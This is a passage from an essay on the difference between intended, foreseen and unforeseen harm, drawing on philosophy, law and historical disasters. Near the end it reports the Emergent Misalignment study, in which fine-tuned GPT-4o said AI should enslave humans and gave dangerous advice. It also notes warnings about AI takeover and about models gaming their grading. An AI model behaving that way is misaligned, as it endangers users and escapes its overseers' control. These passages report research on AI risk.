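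Real air forces have moved from one pilot's kind of bombing to the other's. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* recounts that in June 1940 British pilots had to identify and aim at particular targets, and their orders forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, Bomber Command's orders were simply to aim at the centre of a city.

Most philosophers who discuss the two pilots think that Terror Bomber acts wrongly and that Strategic Bomber may not. Di Nucci looked for this intuition in an experiment and found no evidence of it, so he doubts that it is as common as they suppose.

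### What people do when they intend something

Bratman was more interested in the pilots' psychology than in whether they acted rightly. He notes that a person can accept the difference between a means and a side effect without giving it so much moral weight. "We are planning creatures", he writes in *Two Faces of Intention*, and on his account an intention shapes the rest of a person's plans in ways that an expectation does not.

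Once Terror Bomber has decided to kill the children, he has to work out how, including when the school is full and which bomb will go through its roof. He rules out anything that would prevent the killing, so he opposes a colleague's plan to drop leaflets telling families to leave. If he hears during the flight that the children have moved to a church hall, he changes course.

Strategic Bomber does none of this. He doesn't have to work out how to kill the children, and he can support the leaflets as long as they don't alert the plant's defenders. If the children have moved, he flies on to the plant and is probably relieved.

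Evacuating the children would therefore protect them from Strategic Bomber, but Terror Bomber would go looking for them. The thief at the chemical store switched entrances for the same reason when the owner sealed one. People who merely foresee a harm have no reason to resist a measure that prevents it, and may even help if doing so is easy.

That holds only if the measure doesn't interfere with their own aim. Suppose the town puts anti-aircraft guns around the munitions plant. Strategic Bomber is as persistent about the plant as Terror Bomber is about the school, so he may now fly at night and drop more bombs to be sure of hitting it, which could kill more children. Similarly, a scientist who wants to know how a virus spreads will probably agree to study a harmless relative of it if that would answer her question, but she may look for a way around a ban on the whole subject.

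Di Nucci also objects that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school on purpose if there had been no plant to bomb. Bratman accepts this and says the pilots may differ only in the options they have. So a defence that takes away someone's less harmful option could turn a side effect into a target. Defenders who make the plant impossible to hit would have to consider what the pilot will do instead.

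### Sidgwick and Bentham

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed that, for exact moral or legal discussion, the definition of intention should be broadened to include every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that we cannot escape responsibility for a bad result by saying that we didn't want it, because we chose it along with the result we did want. He treated what people want as a matter of motive, which he separated from intention. For example, someone who lies in court to save a parent has a good motive but may have a wrong intention.

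Suppose a factory owner is certain that his fumes will kill a few neighbours. Sidgwick would say that the owner intends the deaths, and his defence that he only wanted to make paint does seem weak.

Sidgwick's definition works less well for ordinary side effects. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of a shopping trip that wears down a car's tyres. On his definition, the shopper intends to wear down her tyres, though she would gladly own tyres that never wore out. Sidgwick's argument shows that people are responsible for the effects they foresee, but not that they would resist having those effects prevented.

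A puzzle about decisions gives Sidgwick some support. Strategic Bomber considered the children's deaths before deciding, so he seems to have decided on both the bombing and the deaths. If people intend whatever they decide on, then he intends the deaths. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes two replies and finds problems with both. Gilbert Harman denied that such decisions cover both the act and its side effects, while Bratman denied that people intend everything they decide on.

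Jeremy Bentham had already proposed a middle position. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it helped motivate the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but was not motivated by it.

Bentham's example was the death of King William II of England, whom Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely. If he shot the king in order to rob him, the killing was directly intentional as a means. If he shot him out of hatred, the killing was his ultimate aim. If he never thought of the king, or believed there was no danger, the killing was unintentional.

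Bentham therefore kept the distinction that Sidgwick's definition removes. "Obliquely intentional" and "foreseen but unintended" often describe the same case. But suppose Tyrrel saw a one in a hundred chance of hitting the king and took the shot. The death did not appear likely, so it was not obliquely intentional. Yet Tyrrel knew there was some danger, so it does not fit Bentham's description of an unintentional killing either. Many catastrophic risks, including the strangelet disaster, are of this sort.

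Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, thinks both sides are partly right. To decide whether a harm was intended, he asks whether the action would have failed if the harm had not happened. A man named Barrett tried to help friends escape from prison by blowing a hole in the wall, and the explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby. Their survival would not have made his plan fail, so Duff says Barrett did not intend to kill them.

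However, if Barrett was sure people would die, Duff would say he killed them intentionally. Their deaths were a reason against setting off the bomb, and he has to answer for going ahead despite it. By contrast, a man who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will leave footprints, but we wouldn't say he marked the snow intentionally unless there was some reason to leave it untouched. So people can bring about a harm intentionally, in Duff's sense, without intending it.

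### How narrowly can people describe their aims?

Duff's test may seem to let people off too easily. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains oblique intention with an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not want to kill the passengers, and he would still collect the money if they all survived, so by Duff's test he does not intend their deaths.

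Terror Bomber could try a similar defence, saying that he only needs the enemy to believe the children are dead. If they lay unconscious until the end of the war and then woke up, his plan would still have worked.

Some harms are so close to what a person is aiming at that it seems absurd to call them side effects, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be to count as intended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn suggested asking whether someone deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves his purpose. Terror Bomber involves the children in this way, since his plan needs them to be dead or to appear dead. An empty aircraft would have suited the insurance bomber just as well, so he does not involve his victims in Quinn's sense.

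Quinn's rule therefore answers Terror Bomber's excuse but not the insurance bomber's. It also applies to someone who pushes a soldier onto a grenade to shield the others, and arguably to a soldier who throws himself on it, whom most people admire. Quinn thought that involving people in this way could be justified, but that it required a greater benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution to the problem has emerged.

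The problem is less serious for someone designing defences. However Terror Bomber describes his aim, he will still oppose evacuating the school. The insurance bomber would not mind if the passengers missed their flight, but he will try to evade a baggage search as cunningly as a terrorist would, because the search could prevent the explosion he needs. If the only available way to prevent a harm also defeats someone's aim, it hardly matters to the designer whether he wanted the harm as well.

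### Where the law draws its lines

Courts have to draw a line between intending a harm and foreseeing it, even if philosophers cannot agree on one. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have adapted, defines four guilty states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls far below the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

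The factory owner could be in any of these states of mind, or in none of them.

| State of mind | What the owner knows and wants | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He releases the fumes in order to kill a neighbour | Intended |
| Knowledge | He wants to make paint and is practically certain that neighbours will die | Foreseen but unintended |
| Recklessness | He knows that there is a substantial risk of deaths and has no good reason to take it | Foreseen but unintended |
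| None, despite a known risk | He knows that there is a tiny risk and takes every sensible precaution | Foreseen but unintended |
| Negligence | He has no idea that the fumes are deadly, though any reasonable owner would | Unforeseen |
| None, and no known risk | Nobody could have known that the fumes were deadly | Unforeseen |

Foreseen-but-unintended harm ranges from near-murder to blameless bad luck. It excludes negligence, because the sorting depends on what the owner actually knew.

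English law treats some foreseen but unintended harms as intended. In the leading case, the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Intending to cause serious injury is enough for murder in England, but the prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted even that. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him.

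The Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. If a defendant was not trying to kill or seriously injure anyone, jurors may find that he intended death or serious injury only if it was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he knew that it was.

Earlier judges had set a much lower threshold. In the 1970s the House of Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the children inside. The three judges in the majority each gave a different test: whether she foresaw death or serious injury as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious risk.

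Under the *Woollin* test, a jury could find that the insurance bomber intended to kill his passengers. Under the Model Penal Code, he would count as having killed them knowingly. But Lord Steyn accepted that if a terrorist gives a warning and his bomb kills an expert trying to defuse it, the killing might not be murder, since the terrorist may not have thought the death virtually certain. A judge could still give him a life sentence for manslaughter.

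Being certain that an act will cause harm does not always seem to amount to intending the harm. A father who throws his child from a burning house may know that the fall will cause terrible injuries. Ashton reports that the lawyer J. C. Smith proposed that a definition of oblique intention should exclude any result the person is acting to avoid.

The law may soon grade killings more finely by what the killer intended. In its consultation *Law of homicide* (2026), the Law Commission proposed splitting murder into two degrees. A killer who intended to kill would be guilty of first-degree murder, and one who intended to cause serious injury, of second-degree murder. In *Murder, she wrote*, Rozenberg expects the final recommendations in 2028.

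### A 1 per cent chance and a 99 per cent chance

Suppose a paint factory has a 99 per cent chance of killing its neighbours and a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of starting an epidemic. If the people in charge know this and don't want it to happen, both harms are foreseen but unintended. The factory owner has accepted that people will almost certainly die, so more information will not change his mind. Preventing the deaths may require closing the plant or finding a different process. The laboratory's director is counting on nothing going wrong. She might well buy a better filter, or reconsider the work if someone showed her that the true risk was 5 per cent.

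A risk can be large even when its probability is low. A 1 per cent chance of killing a million people means 10,000 deaths on average, slightly more than a 99 per cent chance of killing 10,000. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness seems able to account for this because it refers to the nature of a risk as well as its degree, whereas a test of virtual certainty depends only on probability.

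Small risks also add up. If n laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 laboratories the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent, and with 459 it reaches 99 per cent. Each director can truthfully say that a leak from her own laboratory is unlikely, while the official who licenses all 459 can be almost sure that at least one will leak. He doesn't want a leak any more than they do, but it would be strange for him to call it bad luck when he could foresee it.

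A terrorist intends the deaths he aims to cause even if his plot is unlikely to succeed, and some unlikely side effects might also count as intended in law. Suppose the insurance bomber's device has only a 1 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are then very unlikely, but they are virtually certain if his plan succeeds. In 1993 the Law Commission proposed a definition under which such deaths would be intended, because he knew they would happen if he achieved his purpose.

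### The chairman experiment

Ordinary speakers draw the line in yet another place. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe gave people a short story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

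Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman is just as indifferent in this version and foresees the side effect just as clearly.

Of the people who read the first story, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found similar results with another pair of stories built in the same way, and many later experiments have found the same asymmetry. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about the reason. Feltz's review, *The Knobe Effect*, divides their explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not.

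The result could be a problem for the doctrine of double effect, whose supporters say that some harms are wrong partly because people intend them. If we call a harm intended because we already think it wrong, the argument is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley that will kill one person if someone diverts it. Readers may say that a bystander who diverts it to save five people merely foresees the death, but that one who diverts it to save a rare wildflower intends it.

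Duff's distinction somewhat weakens this point. Knobe asked whether the chairman had acted "intentionally", not whether he had acted in order to harm the environment. On Duff's account, damage to the environment is a reason against the programme, so the chairman causes it intentionally when he goes ahead regardless. A benefit is not a reason against the programme, and it was not his reason for starting it, so he does not cause it intentionally. Duff's account would therefore lead us to expect roughly the gap Knobe found, between 82 and 23 per cent.

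The people who classify AI incidents as intentional or unintentional are nearly always reading about something bad, so they may call a known side effect intentional because they disapprove of it. It would be safer to ask them whether the plan would have failed without the harm, and whether the people responsible would have avoided the harm if doing so had required no sacrifice.

### Blame and prevention in war and business

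Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that intention makes an otherwise permissible action wrong. They think the intention shows what was wrong with the person's reasoning. If they are right, the two pilots' raids could be equally permissible or equally forbidden. The pilots would still behave differently. For example, Strategic Bomber would use a more accurate map to avoid the school, while Terror Bomber would use it to hit the school.

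Terror Bomber may hate what he is doing, and that may affect how harshly we judge him. He will still look for ways round the town's shelters as long as his plan depends on the deaths. But because the deaths are only a means, he has a reason to stop if he learns that killing civilians does not weaken the enemy. A pilot who bombed schools out of hatred would have no such reason. Bentham's two versions of Tyrrel differ in the same way, since the robber would lose interest in the king if his purse were empty, but the enemy would not.

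Strategic Bomber can do much more than Terror Bomber to spare civilians without giving up his aim. The International Committee of the Red Cross's rules of war, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to warn them of attacks where they can. Governments must also move their own civilians away from military targets where feasible. These rules would do little to protect civilians from Terror Bomber, who wants to kill them and would bomb occupied schools instead of evacuated ones.

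Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and under the Model Penal Code he caused the damage knowingly if he was practically certain of it. But his programme did not depend on harming the environment, so the damage was foreseen but unintended. He would presumably accept a cleaner process that cost the same. Because he won't pay extra for one, this is a case of what Critch and Russell call "willful indifference".

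*Contrastive Intentions* helps describe such people by arguing that an intention always involves an alternative, so that someone intends to do one thing rather than another. It sounds wrong to say that the chairman intends to harm the environment, but natural to say that he intends to harm it rather than earn less. This also suggests a remedy, such as a fine or liability for damage, that makes the harmful choice less profitable than the alternative. He may then try to hide the damage from inspectors to protect his profit.

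The case would be different if the damage itself produced the profit. Suppose a company sells water filters and lets its own waste seep into the town's wells because dirty water increases sales. Its managers may feel no ill will towards their customers and care as little about the water as the chairman did about the environment, but they intend the pollution as a means to profit. If someone offered to clean the wells for free, they would have a reason to refuse.

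## How often is a catastrophe truly unforeseen?

After a disaster, people often say that nobody saw it coming. They may mean that no one had thought of the danger. But they may also say it when a few people knew about the danger and the people in charge did not, or when the people in charge had heard about it and carried on.

A search for unknown dangers helps only when nobody has already identified the danger. If somebody gave a clear warning before most past disasters, governments might save more lives by acting on the warnings they already have than by searching for new dangers.

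### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists in Berkeley whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, told Horgan in an interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that he had worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was quickly convinced.

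Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared the energy that burning air would lose as radiation with the energy it would gain from fusion:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates a safety factor, the ratio of the energy that burning air would lose to the energy it would produce. If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. The paper uses the more dangerous value wherever a value was uncertain. The factor still stays above 1, although it falls to about 1.6 at temperatures that only far larger bombs could reach. The paper concludes that there is a remote possibility that the air could burn in some other way, and calls for more work.

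On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a 1979 study that ruled out a nuclear bomb igniting the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, and the water would need to contain about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does.

The physicists had therefore foreseen a harm that could not happen. If they had been wrong to rule it out, the fire would have been foreseen but unintended, although almost none of its victims would have known of the danger. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which gave them a motive to accept a reassuring answer.

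In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the first test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, and notes that the 1946 report gives no estimate of the risk.

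A very small probability can also be misleading because the calculation behind it may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a safety calculation contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then

risk from a mistake = 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

That is 30 times Compton's supposed figure, no matter how small the risk would be if the calculation were right. Ord thinks a 1 per cent chance of a major error was too high for a question like this. He doubts the chance was even that low, because American bomb designers later made a large error in a similar calculation.

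### What the planners of Castle Bravo knew

That error concerned Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test that released 15 megatons instead of about 6. Ord says the neglected form of lithium, lithium-7, contributed more energy than the form the designers were counting on. The United States set off the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses.

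*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) denies that the test's yield came as a complete surprise, although the harm looks unforeseen. It cites a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test, which gave the scientific leaders an upper limit that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". It says the designers thought the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The previous December, the head of the scientific group, William Ogle, had told staff to plan aircraft distances for an even larger explosion.

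Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) gives six megatons as the maximum prediction, so the accounts conflict. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and Ristvet worked for a US defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the planners. Still, a telegram sent before the test is better evidence than what people remembered afterwards.

Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had performed as designed. A seven-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud about the same size as Bravo's. The planners knew that an explosion over a reef would throw up heavy particles that fall back nearby, which is partly why they set off four of the six bombs in the series on barges. They put Bravo on land because they needed elaborate instruments to find out whether it worked.

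So the planners knew that such a test could contaminate the islands, and they relied on the winds to carry the fallout elsewhere. The harm to the islanders was foreseen but unintended, even though nobody had predicted what lithium-7 would do. People can foresee a result without knowing what will cause it. An upper limit on the yield was enough for Ogle to know that he should keep the aircraft further away.

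### Asbestos and the ozone layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class asbestos as a latent risk, which is true only of its early use. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930 another inspector, Edward Merewether, published a study in which about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers had scarred lungs. The following year Britain introduced rules to control the dust, but they applied mainly to factories and did little to protect builders who cut asbestos on site.

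World production of asbestos did not peak until the late 1970s, and Britain did not ban all forms of it until 1999. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, projected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in western Europe over the following 35 years. Most of those people had probably breathed the dust long after Merewether's study.

By then some manufacturers knew a great deal. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of an American asbestos company, wrote to a lawyer at another that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". A carpenter sawing asbestos board in 1960 may have had no idea of the danger, but the company that sold it to him did, so a warning on the board would have helped him more than further research.

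Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a better example of a danger nobody knew about. Chemists developed them as refrigerants in 1928 because they did not burn or poison people, and they passed manufacturers' tests for known dangers. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs throughout the atmosphere, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. As far as anyone knows, nobody had suspected this in the 46 years since CFCs were developed.

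Even Molina and Rowland did not predict the hole in the ozone layer. Like other scientists, they expected a gradual loss around the world. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over its station at Halley Bay was disappearing each spring. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which make the loss over Antarctica much faster. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Scientists had not fully settled the cause of the hole, but it was already clear that less chlorine would be safer.

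### What Exxon predicted

Fossil fuels were a latent risk for longer. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the Earth. He foresaw the effect but did not regard it as a harm, and later wrote that people in cold countries would welcome the change.

Fossil fuel and car companies learned of the danger of global warming well before most of their customers. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes summarise documents showing that the American oil industry's main trade association knew about possible warming by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and General Motors and Ford by the 1970s. By 1977, Exxon's scientists were warning its executives of "potentially catastrophic" warming.

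Supran and colleagues examined 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers, and found 16 forecasts of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of these came from the company's own models. Ten of the 16 matched later temperatures within the margin of error. That number rose to 12 when they allowed for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in forecasts by university and government scientists.

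They also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100 per cent means a perfect match and zero means the forecast did no better than predicting no change. Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

The company's public statements were very different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that "we do not now have a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change" to make reasonable predictions. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have supported campaigns for institutions to sell their fossil fuel investments and advised on lawsuits against oil companies. Readers may therefore want to treat their view of the company's motives with some caution, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

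Managers at Raymond's company foresaw the harm from warming but presumably did not want it. Many drivers who bought the company's petrol in 1980 did not yet foresee it. The harm from the same emissions was therefore either foreseen but unintended or unforeseen, depending on whose knowledge counts.

### Why disasters look obvious afterwards

Readers of these histories today already know that asbestos kills and that the climate has warmed, so the early warnings look clearer to them than they may have seemed at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

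Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In his first experiment, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He did not tell some of them how the war ended, and he gave each of the others one of four possible endings as the true one. All the students then estimated, from the account, how likely each ending had been.

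Students who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. A false ending also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among those told nothing. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or as other students who did not know it would. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability.

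Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in judgements about negligence. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), they asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24 per cent thought it should. Of those told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, 57 per cent called it negligent, although they had the same information about the risk.

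Foreseeability is hard to judge fairly after a disaster. A jury has to decide what a careful person could have anticipated, but its members already know what to look for. Lucy Deane examined several dusty trades in the 1890s, but we remember her for asbestos because of what happened later.

Researchers can more easily establish what people actually knew, because those people may have written it down. The Bravo telegram and Exxon's forecasts date from before the events they describe, so hindsight could not have altered them. But hindsight can still affect which documents researchers look for. After an accident, investigators search for a memo that predicted it and may ignore the many memos that predicted accidents that never happened. They would need to look at those too to find out how useful the warning was.

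### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume had the same difficulty, since it mostly covered warnings that people should have heeded. Its editors asked contributors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That may reduce hindsight bias, but it doesn't make the cases a fair sample of warnings.

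The agency also looked at the opposite mistake, regulating a danger that is minor or does not exist, in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). In the chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had made this mistake. The agency supports the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a plausible and serious danger before scientists have proved it. According to Cambridge Network, critics see the principle as a crude tool that stops new technology.

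Irish Environment reports that only four of the 88 cases were clear false alarms: the US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. In about 30 cases, the evidence showed a real risk. In the rest, either scientists still did not know whether there was a risk or the review found problems in how people had defined it.

The four cases do not show that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", the claim PreventionWeb cites them to support. They make up about 5 per cent of all 88 cases, but 12 per cent of the roughly 34 with a clear answer. If the other 54 or so also turned out to be harmless, harmless cases would make up 66 per cent of the 88.

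Hansen and Tickner started from a list of supposed false alarms, so none of these figures is the share of all warnings that prove false. The figures show that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm without good evidence. To estimate how often warnings are right, a researcher would have to collect them regardless of whether they came true. A project listed on Grantome proposed a similar approach. It would recheck more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973 and look for features that separated the true ones from the false.

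The review also includes little about the downsides of precaution. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated around 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Four mistakes of that size could outweigh the benefits of many cheap and sensible rules.

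On the other hand, a false alarm may have been a reasonable warning. If a precaution works perfectly, it is worth its cost when

chance of harm × size of harm > cost of precaution

A precaution that costs 1 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 100 million is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, on average nine out of ten such warnings will not be followed by a loss, but the government should still act on all ten. Calling the vaccination programme a mistake just because the pandemic did not arrive would be another case of hindsight bias.

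### Mirror life

A recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article by 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024, warned that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it either. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The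 scientists thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project after discussing the dangers with other scientists. Yet a version of the worry had been in print since 2010, when *Wired* ran an article headed "Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science — or Kill Us All". It seems a danger can be public for years before the people best placed to cause it take it seriously.

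Scientists met to discuss the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but the recommendation does not bind laboratories. Researchers also disagree about which work to restrict. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who makes such molecules, has argued against restricting this work too early.

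If everyone keeps to the moratorium, we may never find out whether it prevented a catastrophe or was a response to a false alarm. Anyone who wants to do great harm can also learn from the published warning that mirror bacteria might be worth pursuing. Publishing still seems the better choice, because nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least ten years and the researchers who might create the danger by accident needed to know about it.

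### A result that surprised the experts

An AI experiment shows how a particular failure can surprise people who already worry about that kind of failure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, further training on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, someone asked for help with a program and received code with an undisclosed security flaw.

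The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave answers they classed as misaligned about 20 per cent of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions, the rate was about 6 per cent, so the higher figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

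The flawed code alone does not explain the effect. In experiments by Betley et al., training on the same replies produced almost no misaligned answers when the requests were for insecure code to use in a computer security class. Training on secure code did not produce them either.

The researchers had also surveyed experts before publishing, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others, reports that the experts found the result highly unexpected. Their answers are stronger evidence of surprise than anything researchers might say now, because they came before the result was widely known. Within months, OpenAI researchers had found that a pattern of activity inside the model, which they called a "toxic persona", helped to control the behaviour. They could reverse the effect with a few hundred harmless examples.

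Researchers had warned for years that training might give an AI system aims its developers did not intend, but few of them seem to have expected training on bad code to do this. A company that trained a model on such code in 2024 would have had no particular reason to check how it answered a bored user, while a company doing so in 2026 could have read about the problem first.

### When a risk changes class

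Mirror life and emergent misalignment both began to move out of the unforeseen row of the grid once people published work on them. The table shows how mirror life and three other dangers moved from one class to another.

| Danger | Earlier class | What people learned | Later class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Latent, 1928 to 1974 | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone | Commons, until countries agreed to stop |
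| Fossil fuels | Latent in the nineteenth century | The warming would do serious damage | Commons |
| Mirror bacteria | Unseen by most of the people who hoped to build them | Immune systems might not notice them | Accident, or malicious if someone makes them as a weapon |
| AI takeover | Unseen in the 2020 table | Researchers and companies describe the danger openly | Accident, for developers who accept the warning |

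AI takeover was an odd example of an unseen risk even in 2020, since Cotton-Barratt and colleagues could describe it and cite a 2014 book about it. People had thought of the outcome but knew of no algorithm that could cause it.

It would be much harder now to call an AI catastrophe unforeseen. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worried that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

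The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If one of OpenAI's systems did take over, they would have foreseen the possibility.

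Other developers may have heard the same warnings and sincerely concluded that they are wrong. People can hear a prediction without knowing that it could come true, and some alarming predictions, like Teller's, are false. These developers would not fit easily into either row of the grid. Repeating the warning would achieve little, but new evidence might change their minds. Their case differs from that of a manager who believes the warning but ignores it because safety would cost too much.

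### Knowing a danger in general

Whether a disaster counts as foreseen depends on how precisely we describe it. Altman and Brockman have foreseen that an AI system could escape human control, but they may not know which system would do so, or how. A more specific event, in which a model trained on flawed code started giving dangerous advice, surprised most experts in 2025. Almost every accident would count as unforeseen if foreseeing it meant predicting every detail, but almost none would if a vague worry were enough.

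Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take a middle position, classing a disaster as an accident only if people had some idea of how it could happen. Bravo's fallout was an accident by that test, because the planners understood how an explosion over a reef would spread radioactive dust. The ozone hole is harder to classify, because chemists knew by 1980 that chlorine destroys ozone but did not know about the reactions over Antarctica that would make the damage so severe.

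For prevention, it may be more useful to ask whether people knew enough to take a particular measure. Ogle could keep aircraft at a safe distance without understanding lithium-7, but the designers needed that understanding to correct the predicted yield. An AI company that knows only that its models may behave badly in some unexpected way can test them in stages and limit what they can do. It could remove the cause only if it knew that the trouble came from the code.

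## Does each kind of harm need its own prevention?

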